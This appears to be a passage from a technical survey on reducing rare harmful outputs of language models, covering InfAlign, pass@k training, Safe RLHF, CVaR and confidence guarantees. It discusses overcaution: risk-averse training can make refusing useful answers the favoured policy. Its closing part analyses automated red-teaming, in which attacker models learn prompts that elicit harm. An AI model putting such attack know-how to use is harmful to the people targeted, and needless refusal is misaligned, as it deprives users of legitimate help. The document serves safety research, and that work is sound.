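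These curves suit the two kinds of selection because they give most weight to the answers that decide the result. In best-of-4 at the start of training, when the model is still identical to the reference model, a small improvement to an answer at percentile u changes the result only if the model's other three answers score lower and the best reference answer lies almost exactly at u. The first has probability u³ and the second has probability density 4u³, so the value of the improvement is proportional to u⁶, which is 34 times as large at the 90th percentile as at the median. The slope of exp(10u) increases by a similar factor, 55. For worst-of-4, the value is proportional to (1 − u)⁶, which is 34 times as large at the 10th percentile as at the median. Balashankar and colleagues calculate that t = 10 and t = −10 come close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence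 for n = 4. The plain percentile gives the best trade-off for single answers but not for either kind of selection.

The difference at the bottom of the distribution can be large. Suppose two ideal policies both have a KL divergence of 0.2 nats from the reference model. The first, trained on the plain percentile, reduces the share of answers from the reference model's worst tenth from 10% to 2.8%. The second, trained on −exp(−10u) with β = 0.1, reduces it to about 0.08%, but has a lower average percentile, 0.63 compared with 0.68 for the first.

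### How much did InfAlign gain?

Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign with PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, as the base for both the policy and the reward models. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversation datasets and a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. The competing methods included RLHF with the raw reward and several methods that aim for a high win rate with single answers. Compared with the best of these, InfAlign raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization. On harmlessness, it raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%.

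A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the answers. Its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time on each dataset, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other on such tasks. For best-of-n, the advantage over the other methods was larger at n = 32 than at n = 4, as expected if the mismatch between training and use causes the loss.

The harmlessness result is encouraging, but it is far from protection against a persistent attacker. The attacker in this experiment draws only a few answers and does not reword the prompt. The percentiles also come from only 100 reference answers, so an answer worse than 99.9% of possible answers and one worse than 99.999% will usually both get a percentile of 0. When they do, training does not treat the rarer answer as worse.

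Percentiles also don't measure the absolute level of harm. If every reference answer to a prompt is harmless, the clumsiest refusal gets the same penalty as a dangerous answer to another prompt. A model can also win a worst-of-4 comparison with a harmful answer if the reference model's worst answer is even more harmful.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the reward model, so if any of k attempts is right, it is easy to pick out. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over problems.

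Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with such checkers. The trained models had a higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

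Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and training gives it a 60% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 36%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Minerva. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero.

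They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Part of the evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Sampling the trained model more randomly closed only part of the gap. A small KL penalty, the other obvious remedy, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k.

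Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. They attribute this to the model's training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

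Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes matter more as k grows. Wrongly rejecting a sound solution lowers the base model's score more than the trained model's, because the base model may have only one or two sound solutions among a thousand attempts. To limit this problem, they had the judging model assess each solution several times and compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts.

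Lucky guesses probably explain part of the dispute but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems themselves. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems with a clear verdict, and the trained model had at least one sound solution to four of the six it solved. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

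The crossover doesn't always appear at moderate k. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO beat its base model at every k up to 32 on five benchmarks. Its lead shrank from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 at k = 32, so the base model might overtake it at a larger k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and that further training can lead to results above or below it. The base model's pass@k is therefore not a ceiling, although Yue and colleagues treat it as one.

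### Training for at least one success

If people will use the best of k attempts, developers can train for pass@k directly. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the gradient for each prompt is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

This is the REINFORCE gradient from the RLHF section, multiplied by an extra weight. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time, 0.06 on one it solves half the time, and practically zero on one it solves 99% of the time. Training concentrates on prompts where success is still rare, because further improvement on an easy prompt hardly changes the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

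The simplest algorithm draws k answers and gives all of them the highest reward in the group. A poor answer then gets a high reward just for being in the same group as a good one, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking". *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) avoids it by subtracting the highest reward the group would have had without the answer in question, so an answer gets credit only if it raises the group's maximum. The method draws n answers and averages over all groups of k among them, so k can be any number from 2 to n. It also works for rewards with more than two levels, where the goal is a high average maximum, called max@k. This credit is never negative, so it does not average to zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimate that does, to make training more stable.

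Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on the mathematics benchmark MATH for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. For both models, training for a given k gave the best pass@k, which supports the argument behind InfAlign in a setting with a checker instead of a learned reward. With Gemma 2 9B, training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Changing k during training improved both measures. The advantage of training for multiple attempts is not universal, since in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary training for single answers was already strong at pass@4.

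Raising p on any one prompt raises both pass@1 and pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the drop in pass@1 comes from a conflict between prompts: they all share the same network, so an update that helps one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 3% and lowers it on an easy prompt from 90% to 85%. Average pass@1 falls by 1.5 points, but average pass@8 rises by about 7 points, because eight attempts at the easy prompt still almost always include a success.

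Barakat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five independent runs. On average, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40 points. The gradients of the two objectives started out nearly perpendicular and grew increasingly opposed during training. This trade-off is bad for anyone who can make only one attempt or has no reliable checker to find the right answer among eight.

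In November 2026, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the ideal policy for pass@k with a KL penalty. It is the familiar tilted reference model, except that each prompt has its own penalty strength,

β_eff = β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1)),

where p* is the ideal policy's success probability on that prompt. To find p*, they solve

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β log[p*(1 − p) / (p(1 − p*))],

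where p is the reference model's success probability. With β = 0.5, the success probabilities for a hard and an easy prompt are:

| Prompt | Reference model | Trained for k = 1 | Trained for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 28% | 34% |
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 81% |

For k = 4, the effective penalty is about 18 on the easy prompt and 0.44 on the hard one, so training leaves the easy prompt almost unchanged.

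A developer can therefore train for pass@k without drawing k answers at every step, by estimating p once from reference answers and adjusting the penalty or the reward for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues found that this roughly matched the method of Walder and Karkhanis while drawing only one new answer per prompt at each step. They trained two models on MATH and tested them on AIME 2026, which is harder than MATH and newer than both models. Training for k above 1 usually produced a smaller gain in pass@1 but better results with more attempts. For programming tasks, where the reward was the share of tests passed, they converted rewards to percentiles under the reference model, as InfAlign does, and saw the same pattern.

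The ideal policy is easy to write down, but learning it from experience can take many samples. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that, in a standard model of sequential decisions, learning a good policy for the best of k attempts takes about k times as many samples as learning one for a single attempt. Rare successes count for more when there are many attempts, so the learner has to estimate small probabilities more precisely.

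### When every attempt has to succeed

A model facing a persistent attacker has to stay harmless in all k attempts. If each answer is harmless with probability p, the chance that all k are harmless is p^k. People who rely on an agent without checking its work also need it to succeed every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the share of tasks an agent solved in all three attempts was typically a half to a third of the share it solved at least once.

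Training for p^k reverses the weights. The derivative is kp^(k−1), which is largest where failures are already rare. For k = 100, the weight is 99 on a prompt with a failure probability of 0.01%, 37 at 1%, and 0.003 at 10%. An attacker with 100 tries is almost certain to succeed whether the failure rate is 10% or 9%, so the objective gives almost no reward for improvement on the prompts where the model is most dangerous. A developer could avoid this by starting with a small k and raising it as failures become rarer.

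InfAlign's worst-of-n training doesn't underweight such prompts, because it converts rewards to percentiles, which have the same range for every prompt. For the same reason, it doesn't give dangerous prompts more weight than harmless ones.

p^k and InfAlign's worst-of-n both assume that the attempts are independent, but a real attacker can learn from earlier ones. Poiani and colleagues show the effect of adapting with a choice between two actions, where only the better of two attempts counts. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 90%, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 25%. The best fixed plan is to try each action once, which gives an average reward of 0.59. An adaptive plan raises the average to 0.61 by trying the safe action first, then the risky one if the first attempt worked and the safe one again if it didn't. In some problems with many attempts, adapting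 raises the reward by about 24% or more. An attacker also keeps only the best result, so a model trained against independent draws may be less safe against an attacker who adapts.

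## Can training target a model's worst outputs?

Training against an attacker who draws many answers still relies on a single reward that combines usefulness and harm. Developers can instead score harm separately and limit it. Reinforcement learning works with averages, so the first prominent method of this kind limited average harm instead of applying the more obvious limit to every answer. Later methods try to make the limit depend more on the worst answers.

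### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model. The harm judgements and safety labels train a *cost model*, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a cost c(x, y). The labels give the cost scale a fixed zero point, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward lacks. The predicted chance that an annotator labels an answer unsafe is σ(c), which is 50% at a cost of 0, 99.3% at 5 and 0.7% at −5.

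Dai and colleagues start from the goal of maximizing average reward while keeping c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. This is Christiano's acceptability constraint, with the cost model deciding what is acceptable. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible answer, they replace it with a limit on the average,

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is an adjustable safety margin. Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the left-hand side. Between policy updates, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under.

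Suppose a model's answers to 90 prompts have a cost of −1 each and its answers to 10 other prompts have a cost of +5 each. The average cost is (90 × (−1) + 10 × 5)/100 = −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero although the model answers a tenth of the prompts harmfully. λ then falls towards zero, and training stops penalizing harm. A margin of d = 1 would rule this model out, but the model could comply by lowering the cost of its 90 safe answers to −1.7 without changing the harmful ones. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its predicted chance of harm by less than one percentage point, but it allows the costs of other answers to rise by a total of five points.

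Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. Their method replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so safe answers count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. In the example above, the average becomes 10 × 5/100 = 0.5, which violates the limit. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell during training.

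An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so in theory this restores the limit on every answer. But a model that samples its answers can never fully satisfy that limit, so λ can only rise. Peng and colleagues stop answers from offsetting one another, but at any given λ the penalty is still an average, so a rare harmful answer adds very little to it.

The plain average is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trades reward against cost as the model answers, without changing its weights, starts from expected cost.

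### Training on the worst tenth

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, discards the good answers instead of setting them to zero. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to RLHF, with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J as base models. The algorithm ranks sampled answers by reward and updates the policy on the lowest-ranked ones. It starts with all the data and narrows to the worst answers later, because a model trained on its failures from the start might learn to be harmless without learning the task. The trained policies avoided toxic text on difficult prompts and also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

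Liu and colleagues later replaced the ranking with the formula for CVaR from the first section. A small network predicts a threshold η for each prompt, and each answer with KL-penalized reward G gets the score

η − (1/α) max(η − G, 0).

With α = 10% and η = 0, answers with rewards of 1 and 5 both score 0, so an excellent answer gains nothing over an adequate one. An answer with a reward of −1 scores −10. Each answer above the threshold η pushes it up by one unit and each answer below pushes it down by nine, so it settles where a tenth of the answers lie below it.

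Their model also takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the degree of caution after training. They trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, completing film reviews positively and continuing text without toxicity. The table compares it with models trained by the earlier ranking method at a single level. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

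| Task | Average over | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness | worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews | worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Toxicity | worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

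Training on the worst 10% of outputs improved the worst outputs on every task. On harmlessness there was no trade-off, since the model was also better over the worst 80%. On film reviews there seems to be a trade-off, but results varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.89 may be due to chance.

The most extreme level in these experiments is the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that a model that performs well at the trained levels also performs well between them, but the proof doesn't cover levels below the lowest trained one. Averaging over the worst 10% also gives little weight to very rare failures. If one answer in 100,000 is a disaster, it makes up only one ten-thousandth of that 10%.

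### Comparing whole distributions of harm

A developer who doesn't want to choose a single α could require the trained model to be safer than the reference model at every quantile: its median cost should be lower, and so should its 90th and 99th percentiles. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a constraint from it. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) be the costs at quantile q for the reference model and the trained model. The constraint is

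∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter most. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, and weights only on the highest costs correspond to CVaR. The algorithm estimates both sets of quantiles from sampled answers. It then treats the gap as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, and smooths that problem so that it has a usable gradient.

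The formula is weaker than true dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores quantiles where the trained model is worse. Suppose each model has ten equally likely answers. Under the reference model, nine have cost 0 and one has cost 5. Under the trained model, nine have cost −12 and one has cost 105. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies a requirement of κ = 10 even though the highest cost has risen from 5 to 105. Average cost has fallen by only 0.8, so the trained model would have failed a Safe RLHF limit that required a 10-point fall.

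In general, with equal weights, the left-hand side equals the fall in average cost plus the total worsening at other quantiles. Any model that meets a limit on the average therefore also meets the dominance constraint, but the reverse isn't true. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the worsening vanishes, and report that it typically approaches zero near the end of training. Once it vanishes, the equal-weight constraint is just a limit on the average, so any benefit for the tail has to come from unequal weights.

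The experiments fit this reading. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, with two answers drawn per prompt. According to the cost model, 55% of answers were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The dominance method reached 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a *higher* average cost. Safe RLHF had the better average because the even lower costs of its safe answers compensated for its unsafe ones, which were more than twice as common as in the CVaR version.

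### Risk measured word by word

The term "tail risk" can also refer to extreme changes in a model's token probabilities rather than to harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It trains first on helpfulness pairs and then on harmlessness pairs. In the second step, a penalty compares the model with its state after the first. At each position in an answer, the penalty uses the log-ratio of the old and new probabilities of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The ordinary average of these log-ratios is a KL divergence. The method replaces that average with CVaR or with the tilted average, then adds up the results over the answer.

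The tail in this penalty consists of next words whose probabilities have shifted unusually far, whether or not they lead to harm. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand draws after the first step, and the second step changes nothing, every log-ratio is zero and so is the penalty. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, an earlier paper from the same group, accurately describes this kind of penalty as protection against drifting too far from the reference model. Limiting drift can preserve a model's abilities, but any reduction in harm has to come from the harmlessness pairs.

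Zhang and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs, then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. The trained model was more helpful and more harmless than one trained with Safe RLHF, and its harmlessness scores varied less from prompt to prompt. Less variation suggests fewer very bad answers, but a failure that happens once in a thousand answers has a 92% chance of not appearing among 83.

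A second test, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured whether the model recognized harmful behaviour in 569 recorded interactions. The CVaR version caught 81% of the harmful cases and correctly cleared 49% of the harmless ones, compared with 64% and 40% before training. The tilted-average version caught 91% but cleared only 31%. Recognizing harm in a record is different from rarely causing it, so this test provides little evidence about the model's own worst answers.

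### What a confidence guarantee covers

A method with a probabilistic safety guarantee might seem to settle the matter. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside before training. After training on the rest, they draw m answers to the reserved prompts, calculate the sample mean and standard deviation s of their costs, and compute

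sample mean + t × s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen error rate δ. If this upper bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The theorem says that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ.

"Unsafe" here means that the *average* cost assigned by the learned cost model is above the limit. The model with 90 prompts at −1 and 10 at +5 has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 10%, its upper bound is about −0.36, so it passes. It would still pass with δ at one in a million, where the bound is about −0.27. More test data would make us surer that the average is −0.4, but a tenth of the answers would still be just as harmful.

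The guarantee can fail even for the average when the tail is heavy, because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and the rest have a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, which is over the limit. But a sample of 4,000 test answers has a 67% chance of missing the high-cost answer, in which case every measured cost is −1 and the model passes. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only a known range of costs, not a normal distribution. With the range in this example, it adds about 339 to the sample mean, so no model could pass.

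The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. In the first example, doubling the share of prompts that get harmful answers to 20% would raise the average from −0.4 to +0.2. An attacker deliberately changes the mix by choosing which prompts to send.

The limit itself also has a problem. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons. They leave out the extra terms that Dai and colleagues used to learn from the safe and unsafe labels, so nothing in the training data makes a cost of zero the boundary between safe and harmful.

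The method worked under these assumptions. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%, it never returned a model whose average cost was above zero, which is just enough to put the true failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With Llama3.2-3B, it met all five limits tested, in a single run each, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The method also penalizes the standard deviation of the costs during training, which probably discourages some extreme answers. But unusually safe answers also raise the standard deviation, so the penalty discourages them too.

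A test of this kind could measure failures more directly by counting harmful answers. If none of 4,000 independent answers is harmful, the failure probability is below about 0.06% with 90% confidence. This limits the tail, but a model that answers a million queries a day could still produce up to about 600 harmful answers daily.

### Noise and errors in the tail

The mean of 1,000 sampled rewards uses all of them, whereas the 1% CVaR averages only the lowest 10. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the standard error from 1,000 answers is 0.03 for the mean and about 0.15 for the 1% CVaR. The CVaR is harder to estimate when failures are rare and severe. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a reward of −100 and all others have 0, so the true 1% CVaR is −10. In 37% of batches of 1,000, the bad answer never appears and the estimate is 0. In another 37%, it appears once and the estimate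 is −10. In the rest, it appears more than once and the estimate is −20 or lower.

Liu and colleagues reduce the noise by learning thresholds from all prompts together, and their version usually beat the one that picks the lowest-ranked answers. They also prove that their gradient estimates improve with more prompts and more answers per prompt. Neither result helps when a batch contains no failures.

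Training on the lowest-scoring answers also selects for the scoring model's errors, as best-of-n does with the highest-scoring ones. In the normal-distribution example from the section on best-of-n, where quality and error vary equally, the lowest-scoring 1% of answers have an average score of −3.8 but an average quality of only −1.9. The truly worst 1% have an average quality of −2.7. Part of the training therefore suppresses answers that are merely underrated. Harmful answers that the scoring model overrates are a bigger danger, because CVaR training ignores answers that never enter the low-scoring tail. Pessimism about uncertain scores helps only where the scoring model's uncertainty can be detected.

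Most of the favourable results come from learned scoring models, sometimes the same model used in training, so comparisons with other judges are informative. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers on HarmBench, a set of red-teaming prompts not used in training. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and lost in 25%, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points across three training runs, so the clear lead it had under the cost model nearly disappeared. Two versions with weights that rise smoothly towards the highest costs did better, winning 28% to 30% and losing 20% to 21%. Liu and colleagues also used an independent judge, and its results broadly matched their original scores. They still recommend human evaluation because training against a learned score can produce superficial improvements.

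### Does caution lead to refusals?

CVaR can make refusal the best policy on a prompt where the average reward favours an answer. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 5 with probability 95% and −20 with probability 5%, while a refusal always gets 0. The full answer has an average reward of 3.75, so ordinary training favours it. But its 10% CVaR is −7.5, because the worst tenth of outcomes is half −20s and half 5s, so risk-averse training favours the refusal. That may be the right choice if the −20 represents a patient harmed by bad medical advice, but if the reward model gives the low score only because of the topic, users lose a useful answer and are no safer.

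Published results are mixed on whether training on the worst outputs makes a model less helpful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues found that the CVaR version of their method and a version whose weights rise linearly from the lowest costs to the highest were both less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. The equal-weight version and the two smoothly weighted versions that did well on HarmBench were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Zhang and colleagues observed that Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost, tends to evade or refuse, so refusals also occur without training on the tail.

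The high-confidence method was stricter than Safe RLHF but apparently no less helpful. In comparisons by GPT-4 on 100 prompts, its Llama3.2-3B model won on helpfulness 55% of the time and lost 30%, and won on harmlessness 46% of the time and lost 29%. Extra caution probably reduces helpfulness only slightly while a model still has many plainly harmful answers to remove, but the loss should grow once the remaining risk comes from answers that are usually good.

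### Answers that never come up in training

The ideal RLHF policy makes low-reward answers exponentially rare, as an earlier section showed. Training doesn't reach that policy because an algorithm directly lowers an answer's probability only when it samples that answer. In REINFORCE, the average update against an answer is proportional to the answer's current probability. As the model improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from. CVaR training has the same weakness because it selects the worst cases from the model's own samples. At a level of 1%, simple versions also discard 99 of every 100 answers.

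Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce the first one's bad answers. Its target is the current policy tilted towards low rewards,

π(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z, with t negative,

which is the formula for the ideal RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of −10 and a probability of one in a million, and all other answers have a reward of 0. Under the target it has a probability of about 2.2% at t = −1 and 99.8% at t = −2. A failure that would take a million draws to find now turns up in nearly every draw.

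The second model only approximates this target, so the algorithm reweights that model's answers to correct for the difference. Each training step combines an ordinary REINFORCE update with a second update that lowers the probability of the bad answers. Zhao and colleagues train the second model to cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible, because if it kept producing the same kind, training would not target the others.

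In the simplest experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued a single prompt with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. The new method kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability than standard reinforcement learning did, with practically the same average reward.

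The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 training prompts, and answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a cut-off they chose by reading examples. On new prompts, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad answers than the alternatives did, especially where bad answers were already rare. The alternatives included reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of the method that used only bad answers sampled from the model itself. That comparison supports the explanation that a larger penalty raises the weight of each sampled failure, while the second model supplies more failures.

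The method also seemed to resist an automated attack better. For each of ten prompts, the attack added text designed to provoke a bad answer, and it succeeded if any of 1,000 answers fell below the cut-off. This worst-of-n test is closer than an average to what an attacker experiences, but it used only ten prompts.

Drawing answers from two models takes about twice the computation, so Zhao and colleagues gave their method half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. This trade-off was worthwhile in their main experiments because the models had nearly finished improving. With a weaker KL penalty, which leaves more to learn, ordinary training with the full number of updates did better. The method also might not work on a leading model. If such a model hardly ever gives bad answers at the start, the second model has little to learn from. If the second model does learn, the developer has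 a model trained to be harmful, which someone could steal or misuse.

The approach is also limited by its reward model and its prompts. If the reward model wrongly gives a harmful answer a high score, training does not target that answer. The second model searches for bad answers to prompts the developer already has, so it cannot find failures that occur only on other prompts. Red-teaming is used to find those prompts.

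## Does automated red-teaming improve the worst case?

Automated red-teaming uses an attacking model to search for prompts that lead to harmful answers, and developers can then train the target model on whatever the search finds. How much this improves the worst case depends on what the attacking model has learned to look for. Attacking models are usually rewarded for their average success rate, and they can score high by repeating one easy attack.

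### What does the attacker optimize?

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the usual setup. An attacker model writes a prompt x, the target model answers it, and a classifier gives the probability that the answer is harmful. Let h(x) be the average of that probability over the target's answers. If the classifier is accurate, h(x) is the failure probability for that prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker's policy q to maximize

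E_q[h(x)] − β KL(q ‖ q_ref),

where q_ref is the attacker before training and the penalty keeps its prompts readable.

This is the RLHF objective with harm as the reward, so the ideal attacker multiplies the original probability of each prompt by exp(h(x)/β), up to normalization. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 for a prompt on which the target always fails, 148 for one on which it fails half the time, and 1.1 for one on which it fails 1% of the time. The attacker therefore concentrates on prompts that almost always cause failures and gives very little extra weight to prompts that rarely do. Model A from the first section fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt, so every prompt gets the same multiplier and the ideal attacker is identical to the untrained one. Model B's bad prompts, which fail 10% of the time, would become only about 2.7 times as common.

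The objective also doesn't reward finding a second attack, because an attacker with one prompt that always works already has the highest possible success rate.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Training can push an attacker towards a single attack even when several work equally well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this for an idealized learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. Let p_i be the probability of choosing outcome i, r_i its reward, and r̄ the learner's current average reward. Under continuous gradient ascent on the average reward,

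d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

Suppose an attacker uses attack A 10% of the time and attack B 5% of the time. Both always succeed, and the other 85% of its prompts fail. The average reward is 0.15, so both attacks score 0.85 above average. But the training update for A is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, while the update for B is 0.0425, because the attacker tries A twice as often. If we treat all the failing prompts as one outcome, A is about 7 times as common as B when the attacker succeeds 90% of the time, and more than 20 times as common when it succeeds 99% of the time.

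If A and B were the only options, both would earn exactly the average reward and the formula would give no drift. The paper's argument that collapse happens even with equal rewards therefore holds only if there are also some worse options. Here those are the failing prompts, and a new attacker has plenty of them.

In theory, the KL penalty preserves some variety. If attack A was originally twice as likely as attack B and both succeed equally often, the ideal attacker still uses A twice as often. The penalty preserves much less variety when success rates differ. If A always works, B works 70% of the time and β = 0.1, the ideal attacker uses A about 40 times as often as B.

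In one of the paper's experiments, a learner trained with GRPO moved through a grid towards either of two endings with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. It found both endings early in training but ended up at the first almost every time, so the problem was not a failure to discover alternatives. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs. In the example above, a success with A would then count 10 and a success with B would count 20, so both attacks would be reinforced equally on average. On three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions, this raised the share of solutions that the model found from 10–32% to 44–90%. The experiments did not include red-teaming, where the remedy would require a rule for deciding when two prompts count as the same attack.

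### Which failures should the search find?

Developers can use red-teaming to find the single worst failure, to cover as many kinds of failure as possible, or to reduce the failure rate in ordinary use. A search that serves one of these goals can be poor at the others. Suppose a model has three flaws:

| Trigger | Result | Chance per attempt | Share of ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | Insult | 80% | 1% |
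| Fictional framing | Help with fraud | 30% | 0.1% |
| An odd phrasing | Help with a weapon | 2% | Almost none |

In ordinary use, the model fails on 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.83% of prompts. An attacker trained to maximize its average success rate will converge on slang. Fixing that flaw reduces the failure rate in ordinary use to 0.03%, but the model still helps with the weapon as often as before.

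The attacker will favor the weapon flaw only if its reward reflects severity. If helping with a weapon counts 1,000 times as much as an insult, the odd phrasing has an expected reward of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 per attempt, compared with 0.8 for slang. Someone has to assign a number to each kind of harm in advance, and the attacker still has to find the odd phrasing. Coverage is a practical substitute when nobody knows where the worst failure is, because a search that visits many kinds of failure is more likely to include it. The attacker's success rate, 80% for slang, doesn't measure any of the three goals.

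### How can attackers search more widely?

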